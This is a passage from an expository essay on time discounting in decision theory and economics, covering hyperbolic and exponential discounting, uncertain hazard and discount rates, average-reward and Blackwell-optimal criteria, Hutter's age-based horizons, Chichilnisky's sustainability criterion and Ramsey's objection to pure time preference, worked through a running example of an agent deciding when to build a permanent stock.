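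In the running example, the hyperbolic agent with κ = 1 could sign a contract in period 0 that fines it 0.91 units for every unit it takes from period 10 until the stock is ready. In period 10, taking the unit would bring 0.09 units, while postponing the stock would lose 0.0999, so the agent would start to build. The fine could shrink as the work progresses, and the agent would no longer need it once fewer than 99 periods of work remained.

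A naive agent would see no harm in this contract, but it wouldn't give up any units for it. An agent that knew it would otherwise never build the stock would give up any finite number of units for the contract in period 0, because it values the stock infinitely.

The later selves also have reason to accept the contract. In period 10, the agent would rather start in period 20, but it prefers starting now to never starting. The economists Caliendo and Findley find something similar in a more general setting. With enough selves (in some cases, three), holding an agent to its first self's plan may leave every self better off than letting each self make its own choices.

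Even naive agents can benefit from contracts if somebody else has a reason to offer them. In *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents*, Gottlieb and Zhang (2021) show that when firms contract with naive consumers who give extra weight to the present, the consumers' loss from this bias shrinks towards zero as the contract period gets longer, even if consumers can't commit to staying with the firm. The loss remains if firms don't know how biased consumers are or can't stop them from also signing with other firms.

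## Can uncertainty about the rate make hyperbolic discounting rational?

An agent that faces a known, constant hazard rate discounts exponentially. If it doesn't know the rate, it has to average the exponential curves for the possible rates, and the average isn't exponential. It falls proportionally faster at first than later, because the curves with high rates soon shrink to almost nothing and leave the ones with low rates. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, used this to explain why people and animals seem to discount hyperbolically.

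### From an unknown hazard to a hyperbola

Suppose an agent without time preference faces a constant hazard rate λ to its own existence, so it survives to period t with probability e^(−λt). It doesn't know λ. Its prior, meaning its belief before it has any evidence, is an exponential distribution with mean k, which has density (1/k)·e^(−λ/k). Low rates are therefore more likely than high ones. To find the expected chance of surviving to period t, we average e^(−λt) over all values of λ from zero upwards:

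∫ (1/k)·e^(−λ/k)·e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k)/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt).

This is exactly the hyperbolic discount function with κ = k.

With k = 1, the agent has a 1 in 2 chance of surviving the first period and a 1 in 1,001 chance of reaching period 1,000. Its expected lifetime is still infinite, and so is the value of the permanent stock, because the prior puts enough probability on hazard rates near zero.

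A slightly different prior gives a very different answer. *Diminishing Impatience* (Halevy, 2005) uses a wider family of priors, the gamma distributions, which includes Sozou's. Another member of the family has density λe^(−λ), which falls to zero at λ = 0. The expected chance of survival is then 1/(1 + t)², the squared hyperbola under which the stock is worth only about 0.1 of a unit. So whether the stock is worth everything or almost nothing depends on how likely the agent thinks extremely low hazard rates are, and a young agent has hardly any evidence about that.

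### Survival as evidence

Each period the agent survives is evidence for a low hazard rate, because under a high rate it would probably have ceased to exist early on. After t periods, Bayes' rule gives another exponential distribution, with mean k/(1 + kt). For k = 1, the estimated hazard rate is 1 at the start, 0.09 after 10 periods and 0.001 after 1,000.

The hyperbolic agent with κ = 1 always plans to start building the permanent stock in ten periods and never does. Sozou's agent with k = 1 has the same weights in period 0, so it makes the same plan. But if it survives to period 10, its chance of surviving another 1,000 periods is 11/1,011, up from 1/1,001 in period 0. The 100 units in period 1,010 are then worth 1.09 units to it, more than the single unit on offer, so it starts to build.

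The agent's weights for the remaining periods have all grown by the same factor, as Lattimore and Hutter's theorem requires for time consistency. Halevy proves more generally that an agent that updates by Bayes' rule is time-consistent if and only if its pure time preference is exponential, however the hazard rate behaves. If the hazard rate falls with time, an agent with exponential pure time preference looks more patient about distant dates but never has a reason to abandon its plan.

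He illustrates this with promises that are either always kept or never kept. Suppose 20% are worthless. Someone with no time preference would take $100 today over a promise of $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $88 in expectation. If one person promises her a choice of $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days, the options are worth $80 and $88, so she prefers to wait. When the $100 turns up on day 30, she learns that the promise is good, so she still prefers the $110.

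An experimenter who asked her both questions on the first day would probably classify her as a hyperbolic discounter. Halevy points out that all the experiments he knew of questioned people at a single point in time, and that researchers assumed the preferences would reverse later. He also cites a 1956 study in which children chose delayed rewards more often when they had more reason to trust the person making the promise. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) add that doubt about payment can make exponential discounters look hyperbolic, and that this effect is typically stronger in people who tolerate risk well.

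Uncertainty about the hazard rate doesn't explain why some people pay for commitment, since an agent that only updates on its survival has no use for it. In *Evolution and irrationality*, Collins also questions whether the hazards people faced during their evolution had the distribution that the explanation requires.

Actual mortality also fits hyperbolic discounting badly, since a person's risk of dying rises with age. Halevy shows that the *estimated* risk can still fall if people start out unsure how frail they are and learn from surviving. With an exponential prior, this happens only if a person's initial estimate of her yearly risk exceeds the risk's yearly growth rate. Adult death rates grow by about 9% a year, doubling about every eight years, and hardly any young adult thinks she has a 9% chance of dying this year. The risk that a promise will be broken is a more plausible source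 of hyperbolic weights than the risk of death.

### Why the lowest rate governs the far future

Economists face a similar problem when they evaluate projects whose effects last for centuries, because nobody knows what return capital will earn that far ahead. *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (Weitzman, 1998) argues that we should average the discount *factors* for the possible rates. Averaging the rates themselves gives a very different answer.

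Suppose there is a 99% chance that the right rate is 5% per period forever and a 1% chance that it is 0.1%. The weight at delay t is then 0.99·e^(−0.05t) + 0.01·e^(−0.001t).

| Delay | Part from the 5% rate | Part from the 0.1% rate | Share from the 0.1% rate | Effective rate at that delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1% | 4.95% |
| 50 | 0.081 | 0.0095 | 10% | 4.5% |
| 100 | 0.0067 | 0.0090 | 58% | 2.2% |
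| 200 | 0.000045 | 0.0082 | 99.5% | 0.13% |
| 1,000 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | 0.0037 | over 99.99% | 0.10% |

At a delay of 200 periods, nearly all the weight comes from the unlikely low rate. Discounting at the average rate of 4.95% would give a weight of 0.00005, about 164 times too small. The 5% part shrinks relative to the 0.1% part by a factor of e^(−0.049) every period, so it eventually becomes negligible whatever the initial probabilities.

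If the rate were certain to be 5%, the stock in the running example would be worth about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ of a unit. The 1% chance of a 0.1% rate raises this to 368 units. Even a 1 in 36,000 chance of that rate would make the stock worth more than one unit.

If the offer of one unit returns every period, the stream of single units is worth 30, so the agent builds. It does slightly better if it takes the units for the first 21 periods, while their weight is high, and then builds. If the two rates are hazard rates, an agent that survives to period 21 has raised its probability for the low rate from 1% to 2.7%, just enough for it to start building as planned.

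Weitzman's result is about the rate for comparing two far-off dates. If the rate for the near future is known and high, everything later is still discounted at that rate over that period. For example, if the rate is certain to be 5% for the first 100 periods and has the same 99-to-1 odds after that, the stock is worth only 2.7 units. Weitzman also assumes that a low rate, once it arrives, lasts. If rates drift very slowly back towards an average, he expects his conclusion to hold for dates centuries ahead but not millennia ahead.

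His proof allows one of the possible rates to be zero. With a 1% chance of a zero rate, the weight never drops below 0.01, however long the delay. Each period of the stock is then worth at least one unit forever, so its total value is infinite. *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting* shows that rates close to zero can cause a similar problem. If the rate of pure time preference is uncertain, a tiny probability of such values can push the expected discounted damage from climate change towards infinity.

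### The Weitzman–Gollier puzzle

In 2004 the economist Christian Gollier pointed out that a very similar argument leads to the opposite conclusion. With the weights in the table, a project that costs one unit now and pays 1,000 units in period 200 looks excellent, because the payoff is worth 8.2 units now.

But we could also compare the project with investing the one unit at the market rate until period 200. At 5% it grows to about 22,000 units, and at 0.1% to 1.2 units. The expected amount is about 21,800, so the project looks much worse than investing. As the delay grows, the rate implied by the first test falls toward the lowest possible rate, and the rate implied by the second rises toward the highest.

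In *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?*, Gollier and Weitzman (2009) offer a way to reconcile the two tests. Both tests add up gains and losses from different possible worlds as if a unit mattered equally in all of them. If capital earns 5% for 200 periods, people at the end are enormously rich and an extra unit hardly matters to them, yet the second test counts the loss of 21,000 units in that world at full value. Once we weight each gain and loss by how much it matters to the people who experience it, the two tests agree, and the common rate falls towards the lowest possible one.

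If utility is the logarithm of consumption, Weitzman's original formula is exactly right, because people then consume the same amount today whatever the rate is. In the example, a unit in period 200 matters about 18,000 times less if the rate is 5% than if it is 0.1%. With that correction, the project also passes the second test.

Freeman (2010), in *Yes, we should discount the far-distant future at its lowest possible rate*, also sides with Weitzman. He proves that the test based on future values can reject projects that would raise expected utility.

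Traeger (2012), in *What's the Rate?*, isn't satisfied with the joint resolution, because adjusting probabilities differently for each date could justify almost any formula. He traces the two results to different kinds of uncertainty. If we don't know how fast the economy will grow, rates fall with delay, because a project with a certain payoff also pays off in the worlds where people stay poor, which makes it more attractive at long delays. If we don't know the return on the project itself, its *expected* payoff grows faster and faster as the high returns compound, so rates rise. In Traeger's analysis, both effects make long-term payoffs more valuable than they would be without uncertainty. He notes that the UK and France have adopted falling rates for long-term projects on the basis of Weitzman's reasoning.

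The puzzle doesn't arise for the agent in the running example. Its units already measure value, and it can't invest them, so it has no market return to compare with the stock. If it is uncertain about a hazard rate, the expected number of units it will live to receive depends on its average chance of survival, which is an average of discount factors.

### Rates that keep changing

Farmer and Geanakoplos (2009), in *Hyperbolic Discounting Is Rational*, consider an agent that is unsure of its future discount rates. In their model, the rate follows a geometric random walk. For instance, a coin toss each period might decide whether to multiply or divide the rate by 1.1. According to *The value of the distant future* (Masoliver, 2018), the average discount weight can then fall in proportion to t^(−1/2) at long delays t.

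Coin tosses can show where the square root comes from, if heads raise the rate and tails lower it. A distant date keeps a noticeable weight only if the rate has been low for most of the time until then, which requires heads to stay behind tails. The chance that heads never take the lead is about 8% over 100 tosses and 0.8% over 10,000, so a hundred times as many tosses make it only ten times smaller.

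These weights fall more slowly than a hyperbola, and their sum is infinite. The first million terms of 1, 1/√2, 1/√3, ... add up to about 2,000, compared with about 14 for 1, 1/2, 1/3, .... A permanent stock of any size therefore has infinite value, whatever the delay.

The strength of this argument depends on whether rates really follow a geometric random walk. Said (2018), in *Hyperbolic discounting*, mentions a 2003 study in which that model fitted two centuries of US bond rates better than the alternatives it tested. But Masoliver and his colleagues examined several other models, including some in which rates tend to return to an average, and all of them eventually gave exponential weights for a wide range of settings. They also found that interest rates after inflation, in 14 countries over 87 to 318 years, were negative about a quarter of the time, whereas a geometric random walk can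 never go below zero. The evidence therefore supports the slow decline over the first few decades better than it supports the infinite sum.

An agent might instead know that its weights are hyperbolic but not how steep they are. Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko (2017) show in *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future* that at long delays, the agent's average weight approaches that of a single hyperbola whose κ is the harmonic mean of the possible values (the reciprocal of the average of 1/κ). With a 99% chance of κ = 0.05 and a 1% chance of κ = 0.001, the harmonic mean is 0.034.

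At long delays a hyperbolic weight is close to 1/(κt), so the weight for the low value settles at 50 times the weight for the high value. After we multiply each weight by its probability, the low value supplies about a third of the total, so it never dominates as it does with exponential weights.

### Noisy forecasts

Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, derive hyperbolic behaviour without a hazard or a time preference. Their agent is perfectly patient but has to estimate future rewards by imagining them. Its impressions are right on average but noisy, with variance that grows in proportion to the delay. A good forecaster adjusts for the noise by moving its estimate towards what is normal for rewards of that kind.

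If the normal reward is zero, the agent's average estimate of a reward u at delay t is u/(1 + αt), where α is the variance of the noise added per period divided by the variance of rewards in general. With α = 0.05, the agent's average estimate of a 100-unit reward 20 periods away is 50 units. To an observer who knows the true value, this looks like hyperbolic discounting with κ = 0.05.

The resemblance is weaker if the normal reward isn't zero. If it is 10 units, for example, then at a delay of 1,000 periods the agent's average estimate is 11.8 for a reward of 100 units and 9.8 for a reward of 1 unit. The agent undervalues large distant rewards, as a discounter would, but it overvalues small ones, which no discounter does.

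Like a hyperbolic discounter, this agent can reverse its preferences as a reward gets closer, because its forecasts improve. But it doesn't want to bind its later selves, who will know more than it does now. Gabaix and Laibson also predict that people will seem more patient about things they have experience with. They cite a study of monkeys that seemed to discount by 10% per second in an abstract computer task, but hardly at all when the task resembled foraging.

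### Impatience without uncertainty

We can separate these explanations from pure time preference by removing the uncertainty. If Sozou's agent became certain that it would survive, it would give every period the same weight and start building the stock at once. Gabaix and Laibson's agent would do the same if it knew the exact terms, as the agent in the running example does. An agent with κ = 1 as a pure time preference would still never start. Sozou's hypothesis equates the value of a delayed reward with its expected value, so it leaves out impatience, as *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* notes.

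An unknown hazard doesn't weaken an existing time preference either. If the agent with γ = 0.95 also faces an unknown hazard with k = 0.05, the two weights multiply. Its weight at a delay of 1,000 periods falls from 5.3 × 10⁻²³ to about 10⁻²⁴, so it has even less reason to build.

Weitzman's averaging could make an impatient agent build the stock, but only if the agent is unsure how strong its time preference should be. Suppose the 5% and 0.1% rates are two candidates for the right rate of pure time preference. The agent again plans to take units for 21 periods and then start building. When period 21 comes, its survival is no evidence about which candidate is right. If it averages over the same odds again, counting delays from the current period, it will put off the stock for another 21 periods, and will keep doing so forever. Halevy, crediting the economist Omar Azfar, notes that an unknown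 discount rate leads to inconsistent choices of this kind.

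## What if the agent does not discount, or discounts less as it ages?

An agent that gives every period the same weight will accept a delay of 1,000 periods, because the finished stock soon makes up for the lost units. But if waiting always makes a reward a little better, the same agent may keep waiting and never collect it.

### Immortal agents are lazy

Hutter says that immortal agents are lazy, and illustrates this with an agent that gets nothing until it acts. If it first acts at step k, it gets a single reward of (k − 1)/k. Acting at step 2 brings 1/2, and acting at step 100 brings 0.99. An agent that lives for m steps and doesn't discount therefore waits until step m to act. An immortal agent that keeps waiting for a larger reward never acts and gets nothing.

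Like the agent that looked only two steps ahead, the immortal agent never collects its reward. The two-step agent kept changing its mind, but the immortal agent's ranking stays the same. At every step, it prefers acting at step 101 to acting at step 100, acting at step 102 to acting at step 101, and so on. It has no best plan, because acting one step later is always better, but postponing forever brings nothing.

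*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives a second example. After s days of work in a row, an agent can take s² days of holiday, and only the holidays have value. If it lives for 10,100 days, its best plan is to work for the first 100 and rest for the other 10,000. Alternating two days of work with four days off would give it only about 6,733 days of holiday. The longer the agent lives, the longer it should work at the start, so an immortal agent works forever.

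Here, though, an immortal agent has a much better plan. It can work for one day and rest for one, work for two and rest for four, work for three and rest for nine, and so on. In the long run, almost every day is a holiday. The agent goes wrong by extending the best plan for a finite life to an infinite one. The first example has no similar solution, because the agent can collect only once.

The Doubling Box is a more extreme version of the first example. A sealed box holds one unit, and its contents double every day until the agent opens it. Waiting another day always doubles the reward, but an agent that never opens the box gets nothing. The puzzle doesn't depend on time passing. An agent that could name any whole number and receive that many units would also have no best answer.

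A cap on the agent's utility doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the box is worth 5 units on the first day, 7.5 on the second, 8.75 on the third, and so on towards a limit of 10. Each day's wait still adds something, so an agent that doesn't discount has no reason to open the box on any particular day.

The agent could also leave the decision to chance. If it tosses a coin each day and opens the original box on heads, it waits one day on average and its expected number of units is infinite, but half the time it gets just one unit. A plan with a lower daily chance of opening the box also has an infinite expected value and tends to bring more units, so the agent still has no best plan.

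A finite memory does determine when to open the box. An agent that can count only so far can carry out only a limited number of plans without chance or outside help, and one of these waits longest before opening it.

A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible faces the same problem. It can use its resources to make paperclips now, or to gather more resources and make more paperclips later. If its resources can keep growing, gathering more is better in every period, so it never makes any paperclips.

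### When growth outruns discounting

Discounting can stop the postponement, but only if growth is slow enough. Suppose the machine's resources grow by a fraction g each period, and it can turn them into paperclips once. Like the agent that could keep enlarging its stock by 6% a period, it stops waiting only if

γ(1 + g) < 1.

With γ = 0.95 and 3% growth, each period of waiting multiplies the discounted value by 0.95 × 1.03 = 0.9785, so the machine makes its paperclips at once. With 10% growth, the multiplier is 1.045, so it invests forever. An agent would open the Doubling Box only if its discount factor were below one half.

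If growth slows down, an exponential discounter eventually collects:

| How the reward grows | Collected with γ = 0.95 | Collected without discounting |
|---|---|---|
| By 10% per period | never | never |
| By 3% per period | at once | never |
| As the cube of the number of periods | in period 58 | never |
| 5, 7.5, 8.75, … towards 10 | on day 4 | never |
| (k − 1)/k | at step 5 | never |

If the reward is capped, an exponential discounter always has a best date to take it. After some date, even the maximum reward, once discounted, is worth less than a reward available now, so only finitely many dates need comparing. This assumes finitely many decisions before each date. If the capped box could grow infinitely often within a single day, at shorter and shorter intervals, even an exponential discounter could keep postponing within that day.

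But it would be odd to add discounting to the machine's goal just to get it to stop. If it values a paperclip in period 1,000 as much as one today, giving it a discount factor of 0.95 changes its goal. A best plan for the original goal is hard to find, but that isn't evidence that later paperclips are worth less.

### Average reward

The permanent stock has a fixed size, so the agent in the running example gains nothing by waiting for it to grow. But without discounting, we can't compare the plans by adding up their units, because building the stock and taking single units forever both have an infinite total.

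Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, recount two ways around this problem. One is to discount. The other, which Ronald Howard examined in 1960, is to average the value per period over a longer and longer stretch of time:

average reward = the limit of (u₀ + u₁ + … + u_T)/(T + 1) as T grows.

Economists also consider this rule for policies that affect many generations. *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (2025) studies the conditions that lead to it.

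In the running example, building the stock gives an average reward of 100, and taking single units forever gives 1. An agent that maximises average reward therefore wants the stock, however long it takes to build.

But the starting date makes no difference to this agent. If it takes single units for a million periods before it starts, its average after a billion periods is still 99.9, and the limit is exactly 100. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) point out in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that nothing the agent collects in a finite time affects its long-run average.

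Because of this indifference, a tiny change in the agent's policy can greatly change its average reward. Suppose that in each period the agent starts to build with a probability of one in a billion, and otherwise takes the unit. It will almost surely start at some point, so its average reward is 100, the same as if it started now. If we lower the probability to zero, the average drops to 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that such jumps can cause problems for learning methods that improve a policy in small steps.

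An agent that values only the eventual number of units is also indifferent to when the stock arrives. If a paperclip maker cares only about how many paperclips exist once the number has stopped changing, it wants the stock of 100 but doesn't mind whether the stock is ready in period 1,000 or period one billion. It differs from the average-reward agent only if the number never settles. For example, a stock that alternates between 0 and 200 has an average of 100 but no eventual number.

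Sometimes there is no long-run average either. In an example from Hutter, an agent gets 1 unit for one period, nothing for two, 1 unit per period for four, nothing for eight, and so on. Its average keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. According to *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, how we may rank streams without a long-run average depends on which further conditions we accept.

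Hazards can also change what the average-reward agent does. If the building site has a 1% chance of disappearing each period before the agent starts, each period of waiting lowers the agent's expected average reward by 0.99 units, so it starts at once.

The effect is different if the stock itself remains at risk. Suppose that each period there is a one-in-a-million chance that a disaster destroys the stock, after which the agent can only take single units. The stock will almost surely be lost eventually, so the long-run average is 1 whether or not the agent builds it. The agent is therefore indifferent to whether it builds the stock, even though doing so would yield about 99 million extra units.

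### Blackwell optimality

A natural improvement is to compare long-run averages first and use finite gains to break ties. In 1962 the mathematician David Blackwell suggested looking for policies that are best for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1, which are called Blackwell optimal.

Dewanto and Gallagher show how this works by splitting the discounted value of a policy into parts. When γ is close to 1,

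discounted value ≈ average reward/(1 − γ) + a fixed gain or loss,

with an error that shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. If the agent in the running example starts to build in period n, this becomes

100/(1 − γ) − 100,000 − 99n.

The 100,000 is what the agent misses during construction, compared with having the stock all along, and it is the same for every starting date. The agent loses another 99 units for each period it waits, because it gains one unit now and loses 100 later. The Blackwell-optimal agent therefore chooses n = 0 and starts at once.

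It also builds the stock when the hazard is one in a million. All the averages are 1 in that case, so it chooses the stock for the 99 million extra units.

The mathematician Arthur Veinott turned this idea into a series of tests. The first keeps the policies with the highest average reward, the second keeps those among them with the largest fixed gain, and later tests compare ever finer differences. In a problem with finitely many states, a finite number of tests will find a Blackwell-optimal policy, and the running example needs only the first two.

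Blackwell proved that every problem with finitely many states and actions has at least one Blackwell-optimal policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik summarise a proof, which uses the fact that the difference between any two policies' discounted values is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Unless this difference is always zero, it is zero at only finitely many values of γ, so the ranking of the two policies changes only finitely often as γ rises towards 1.

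For instance, the difference between building at once and never building is

(100γ^1000 − 1)/(1 − γ),

which is zero only at γ = 0.9954, the critical discount factor from before. The agent could stop working at any of the 1,000 stages, so there are 2^1000 policies that depend only on the stage and don't involve chance. This number is enormous but finite. So there is a last discount factor at which any two of these policies change places, and whichever policy is best above it stays best.

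A Blackwell-optimal policy is best at every high enough discount factor, but this proof leaves open that other policies may tie with it at one of those factors without being Blackwell optimal. An agent that looked for a best policy at that factor might find one of them instead. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that every finite problem also has a *Blackwell discount factor*, above which every best policy for discounted reward is Blackwell optimal. They also calculate an upper limit for it when the rewards and probabilities are ratios of whole numbers. Anyone who knows the problem exactly can then choose a discount factor above the limit and use the standard methods for discounted reward, which are much simpler than the known methods for finding Blackwell-optimal policies directly.

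The limit differs from problem to problem. A longer delay always requires a higher discount factor, so no single factor is high enough for all problems.

A problem that isn't finite may have no Blackwell-optimal plan. In Hutter's lazy agent example, an exponential discounter should act at the first step k for which k² is at least 1/(1 − γ). That is step 5 for γ = 0.95, step 100 for γ = 0.9999 and step 1,000 for γ = 0.999999, so no single step is best for all discount factors close to 1.

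### A horizon that grows with age

Instead of choosing one discount factor for life, an agent could look further ahead as it gets older. Hutter studies an agent that gives period k the weight

1/(k(k + 1)),

where k is the agent's age and starts at 1. The first four weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and 1/20.

Each weight equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), so when we add up all the weights from age k onwards, everything except the first 1/k cancels. The remaining weight is 1/k at age k and half as much, 1/(2k), at age 2k. The effective horizon at age k is therefore exactly k periods. An agent of age 10 looks about 10 periods ahead, and an agent of age 1,000 looks about 1,000. Hutter remarks that people seem to do something similar, since someone who is k years old rarely plans more than about k years ahead.

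The agent becomes more patient without ever changing its mind, because its weights belong to dates, not delays.

Suppose this agent faces the running example with the returning offer of one unit. At age k, starting to build is worth 100/(k + 1,000), and never building is worth 1/k. From age 11 on, starting at once is better than never starting. But it may be better still to take a few more units first. Postponing by one period gains the weight on the current period and loses 100 times the weight on the period in which the stock would have been ready. It is worthwhile as long as

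1/(k(k + 1)) > 100/((k + 1,000)(k + 1,001)).

This holds only up to age 110. The agent takes single units until age 111, then builds the stock and has it at age 1,111. At age 1, this plan is worth 1.081, compared with 1 for never building and 0.0999 for building immediately. At age 111, the agent still prefers to start building.

| Delay D | Age at which the agent starts | Age at which the stock is ready |
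|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 11 |
| 100 | 11 | 111 |
| 1,000 | 111 | 1,111 |
| 10,000 | 1,111 | 11,111 |
| 1,000,000 | 111,111 | 1,111,111 |

The agent starts building at an age of roughly D/(√(S/K) − 1), so it eventually builds any stock with S larger than K, however long the delay. No exponential discounter can do this. At age 111, the agent's effective horizon is only about a ninth of the delay, but the stock is large enough to compensate.

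Hutter also compares discounted value with average reward. To put them on the same scale, he divides the discounted sum by the total remaining weight, which gives a weighted average of future rewards. He proves that if this weighted average converges as the agent ages, and the ordinary long-run average also exists, the two limits are equal. This holds for any weights that never rise and have a finite sum. In the running example, both limits are 100 for an agent that builds and 1 for one that doesn't. The result compares two measures of the same stream, so it doesn't imply that an exponential discounter chooses the stream with the higher average.

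A growing horizon matters when good and bad stretches get longer. Suppose an agent gets 1 unit for one period, nothing for two, 1 unit per period for three, nothing for four, and so on. The long-run average is 1/2. An exponential discounter's value swings between almost 0 and almost 1, because the stretches eventually become much longer than the agent's horizon. With Hutter's weights, the horizon grows fast enough to cover more and more stretches, so the value approaches 1/2. Hutter adds that a learner with such weights can avoid settling on a worse option forever.

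The agent's behaviour depends on when we start counting its age. If something unexpectedly resets the count to 1 every 100 periods, the agent never reaches age 111 and never builds the stock. Two agents with the same options can also choose differently just because one of them is older.

Because the weights fall slowly, the agent is also more likely to postpone a growing reward. Suppose the agent can collect a reward once, and the reward grows by 3% per period. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.95 collects it immediately. With Hutter's weights, waiting from age k to age k + 1 multiplies the reward's discounted value by 1.03 × k/(k + 2), which is above 1 from age 67 on. An agent at age 1 loses by waiting one period, but it values collecting at age 400 about 1.65 times as much as collecting immediately. Later dates are better still, so the agent has no best date and may never collect. The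 same is true if the reward grows only as the square of the agent's age.

In his 2003 work, Hutter thought that limiting an agent's horizon to its age might be enough for all practical purposes, but for theoretical reasons he preferred weights based on the length of the shortest computer program that outputs each date. These weights give an effective horizon that grows faster than any computable function, but no program can calculate them exactly.

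### Giving both the present and the future a say

An exponential discounter practically ignores the distant future, while an average-reward agent ignores any finite stretch of time. Chichilnisky (1996), in *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*, looks for a rule that does neither. She proposes two axioms:

- **No dictatorship of the present.** The present is a dictator if, whenever the rule ranks one stream above another, there is a date after which no change to the streams could reverse the ranking.
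- **No dictatorship of the future.** The future is a dictator if changes before any given date, however large, can never reverse a ranking.

If each period's value is capped, exponential discounting violates the first axiom, because nothing after a certain date can outweigh a single unit now. Average reward violates the second. According to Chichilnisky, the rule that compares running totals and several others also do not satisfy her conditions.

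Her own criterion adds a term for the long run to the discounted sum:

value = u₀ + γu₁ + γ²u₂ + … + α × (the level that u approaches in the long run),

where α is a positive number that sets the importance of the long run. Everyone who lives in a particular period counts through the discounted sum, and the last term keeps the distant future from fading to nothing.

In the running example with α = 1, the plans compare as follows:

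| When the agent starts to build | Discounted part | Long-run part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 0 | almost 0 | 100 | 100.0 |
| Period 10 | 8.0 | 100 | 108.0 |
| Period 100 | 19.9 | 100 | 119.9 |
| Period 1,000 | just under 20 | 100 | just under 120 |
| Never | 20 | 1 | 21 |

Each postponement increases the discounted part and leaves the long-run part unchanged, so starting later is always better. But never starting loses 99 units in the long-run part. The agent therefore has no best plan, for the same reason that Hutter's lazy agent has none. This is true for any α above zero.

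This doesn't happen in every problem. If γ is above 0.9954, the discounted part also favours starting at once, so the two parts agree and there is a best plan. Chichilnisky (2009) gives a theorem on when best plans exist under her criterion. Any such theorem must exclude some simple problems, including the running example with γ = 0.95.

Even when a best plan exists, the agent may not carry it out. *A New Class of Problems in the Calculus of Variations* (2015) shows this by replacing the long-run term with a second discounted sum with a much higher discount factor. As that factor approaches 1, the result approaches Chichilnisky's criterion.

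Suppose the second discount factor is 0.9999, and we scale the second sum so that a constant stream of 100 units counts as 100. With α = 1, the agent in the running example now has a best plan, which is to take single units for 93 periods and then build. But when it recalculates in period 93, the best plan is again to wait 93 periods. Like the hyperbolic agent that always planned to start in ten periods, it never builds the stock. If the second factor is 0.999999, the agent always plans to start in 180 periods. As the factor approaches 1, the planned delay grows, and in the limit there is no best starting date.

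Tying the agent's weights to dates would make it time-consistent and stop it from changing its ranking, but every later start would still be better than the one before. In period 100, the agent would give the current unit its original weight of 0.0059 and leave α unchanged, so postponing would still gain 0.0059 and lose nothing in the long-run part.

### An investment over a huge number of periods

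*Extending Games beyond the Finite Horizon* (Sakahara and Sato, 2025) considers an investment that pays off only after an extremely long time. Its number system includes "huge" whole numbers, which are larger than any ordinary finite number. The system also treats totals as equal if people couldn't tell them apart, just as a heap of a billion one-dollar bills looks the same as a heap of a billion and one.

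In one example, an investor decides whether to pay a small cost in each of τ periods, where τ is huge. If the investor pays every time, the overall gain is τ. An investor who misses a single payment loses everything invested so far, and one who never invests gets zero.

If the investor adds up the payoffs without discounting, investing in every period is a stable plan. The gain is huge, and no later self has a reason to abandon the plan as long as all the earlier selves have invested. If any earlier self failed to invest, the plan is to stop.

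With any ordinary discount factor below 1, the investor never invests. The gain is so far away that its discounted value is indistinguishable from zero, while the losses in the first few periods still count.

Sakahara and Sato find the same pattern when the benefit comes first. Suppose a food gives 1 unit of pleasure now but causes 2 units of harm after a huge number of periods. Someone who discounts always eats the food, while someone who adds up the payoffs without discounting avoids it until only a finite number of periods remain, when the harm can no longer arrive before the end.

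Simple addition works in the investment example because the alternative is worth nothing. In the running example, it would make the agent indifferent, because one unit per period for a huge number of periods gives a huge total, and in this number system that total equals the total from 100 units per period. Sakahara and Sato describe players with such totals as having lost interest in further gains.

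Another rule adds up the differences between two streams. Under this rule, the agent builds the stock because it gains 99 units per period for a huge number of periods, and it starts at once because it loses 99 units overall for each period it waits. If the agent instead compares average payoffs over all τ periods, it wants the stock but, as before, doesn't care about a finite delay.

A patient enough discounter will make an investment of ordinary length. Suppose the investor pays 1 unit in each of 1,000 periods and then receives 2,000 units, for an overall gain of 1,000. With γ = 0.95, the payments have a present value of 20 units and the payoff is worth about 10⁻¹⁹, so the investor refuses. With a discount factor above about 0.9987, the investor accepts. If the investment takes a million periods and the payoff is two million units, the discount factor must be above about 0.9999987. When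 the number of periods is huge in Sakahara and Sato's sense, no ordinary discount factor below 1 is high enough.

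## Should an agent value units less merely because they come later?

Few people object to an agent that discounts later units because of risk or because it can invest earlier ones. Pure time preference, which means valuing units less merely because they come later, is more controversial. Many philosophers consider it a mistake, while most economists treat it as a taste that is neither irrational nor rationally required.

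### Ramsey's objection

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) asked how much of its income a nation should save. He gave enjoyment the same weight whenever it came, because he thought discounting later enjoyment was "ethically indefensible" and arose "merely from the weakness of the imagination".

Callender recounts in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* that many earlier economists had held similar views. In 1871 William Stanley Jevons wrote that a being of perfect good sense would give future pleasures the same weight as present ones, after allowing for their uncertainty. Arthur Pigou later blamed time preference on a faulty "telescopic faculty" that makes distant pleasures look small.

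Without discounting, many different plans can give a nation that lasts forever an infinite total of enjoyment. Ramsey therefore looked for the plan with the smallest total shortfall from "Bliss", his name for the highest level of enjoyment that the economy could reach or approach.

In the running example, Bliss is 100 units per period. The total shortfall is finite for an agent that builds the stock and infinite for one that never does. Each period the builder waits adds to its shortfall, so under Ramsey's method, as under Blackwell optimality, the agent should start immediately. The need for finite totals is therefore a weak reason to discount here. But the method requires a highest level, so it doesn't work for a paperclip machine whose resources grow without limit.

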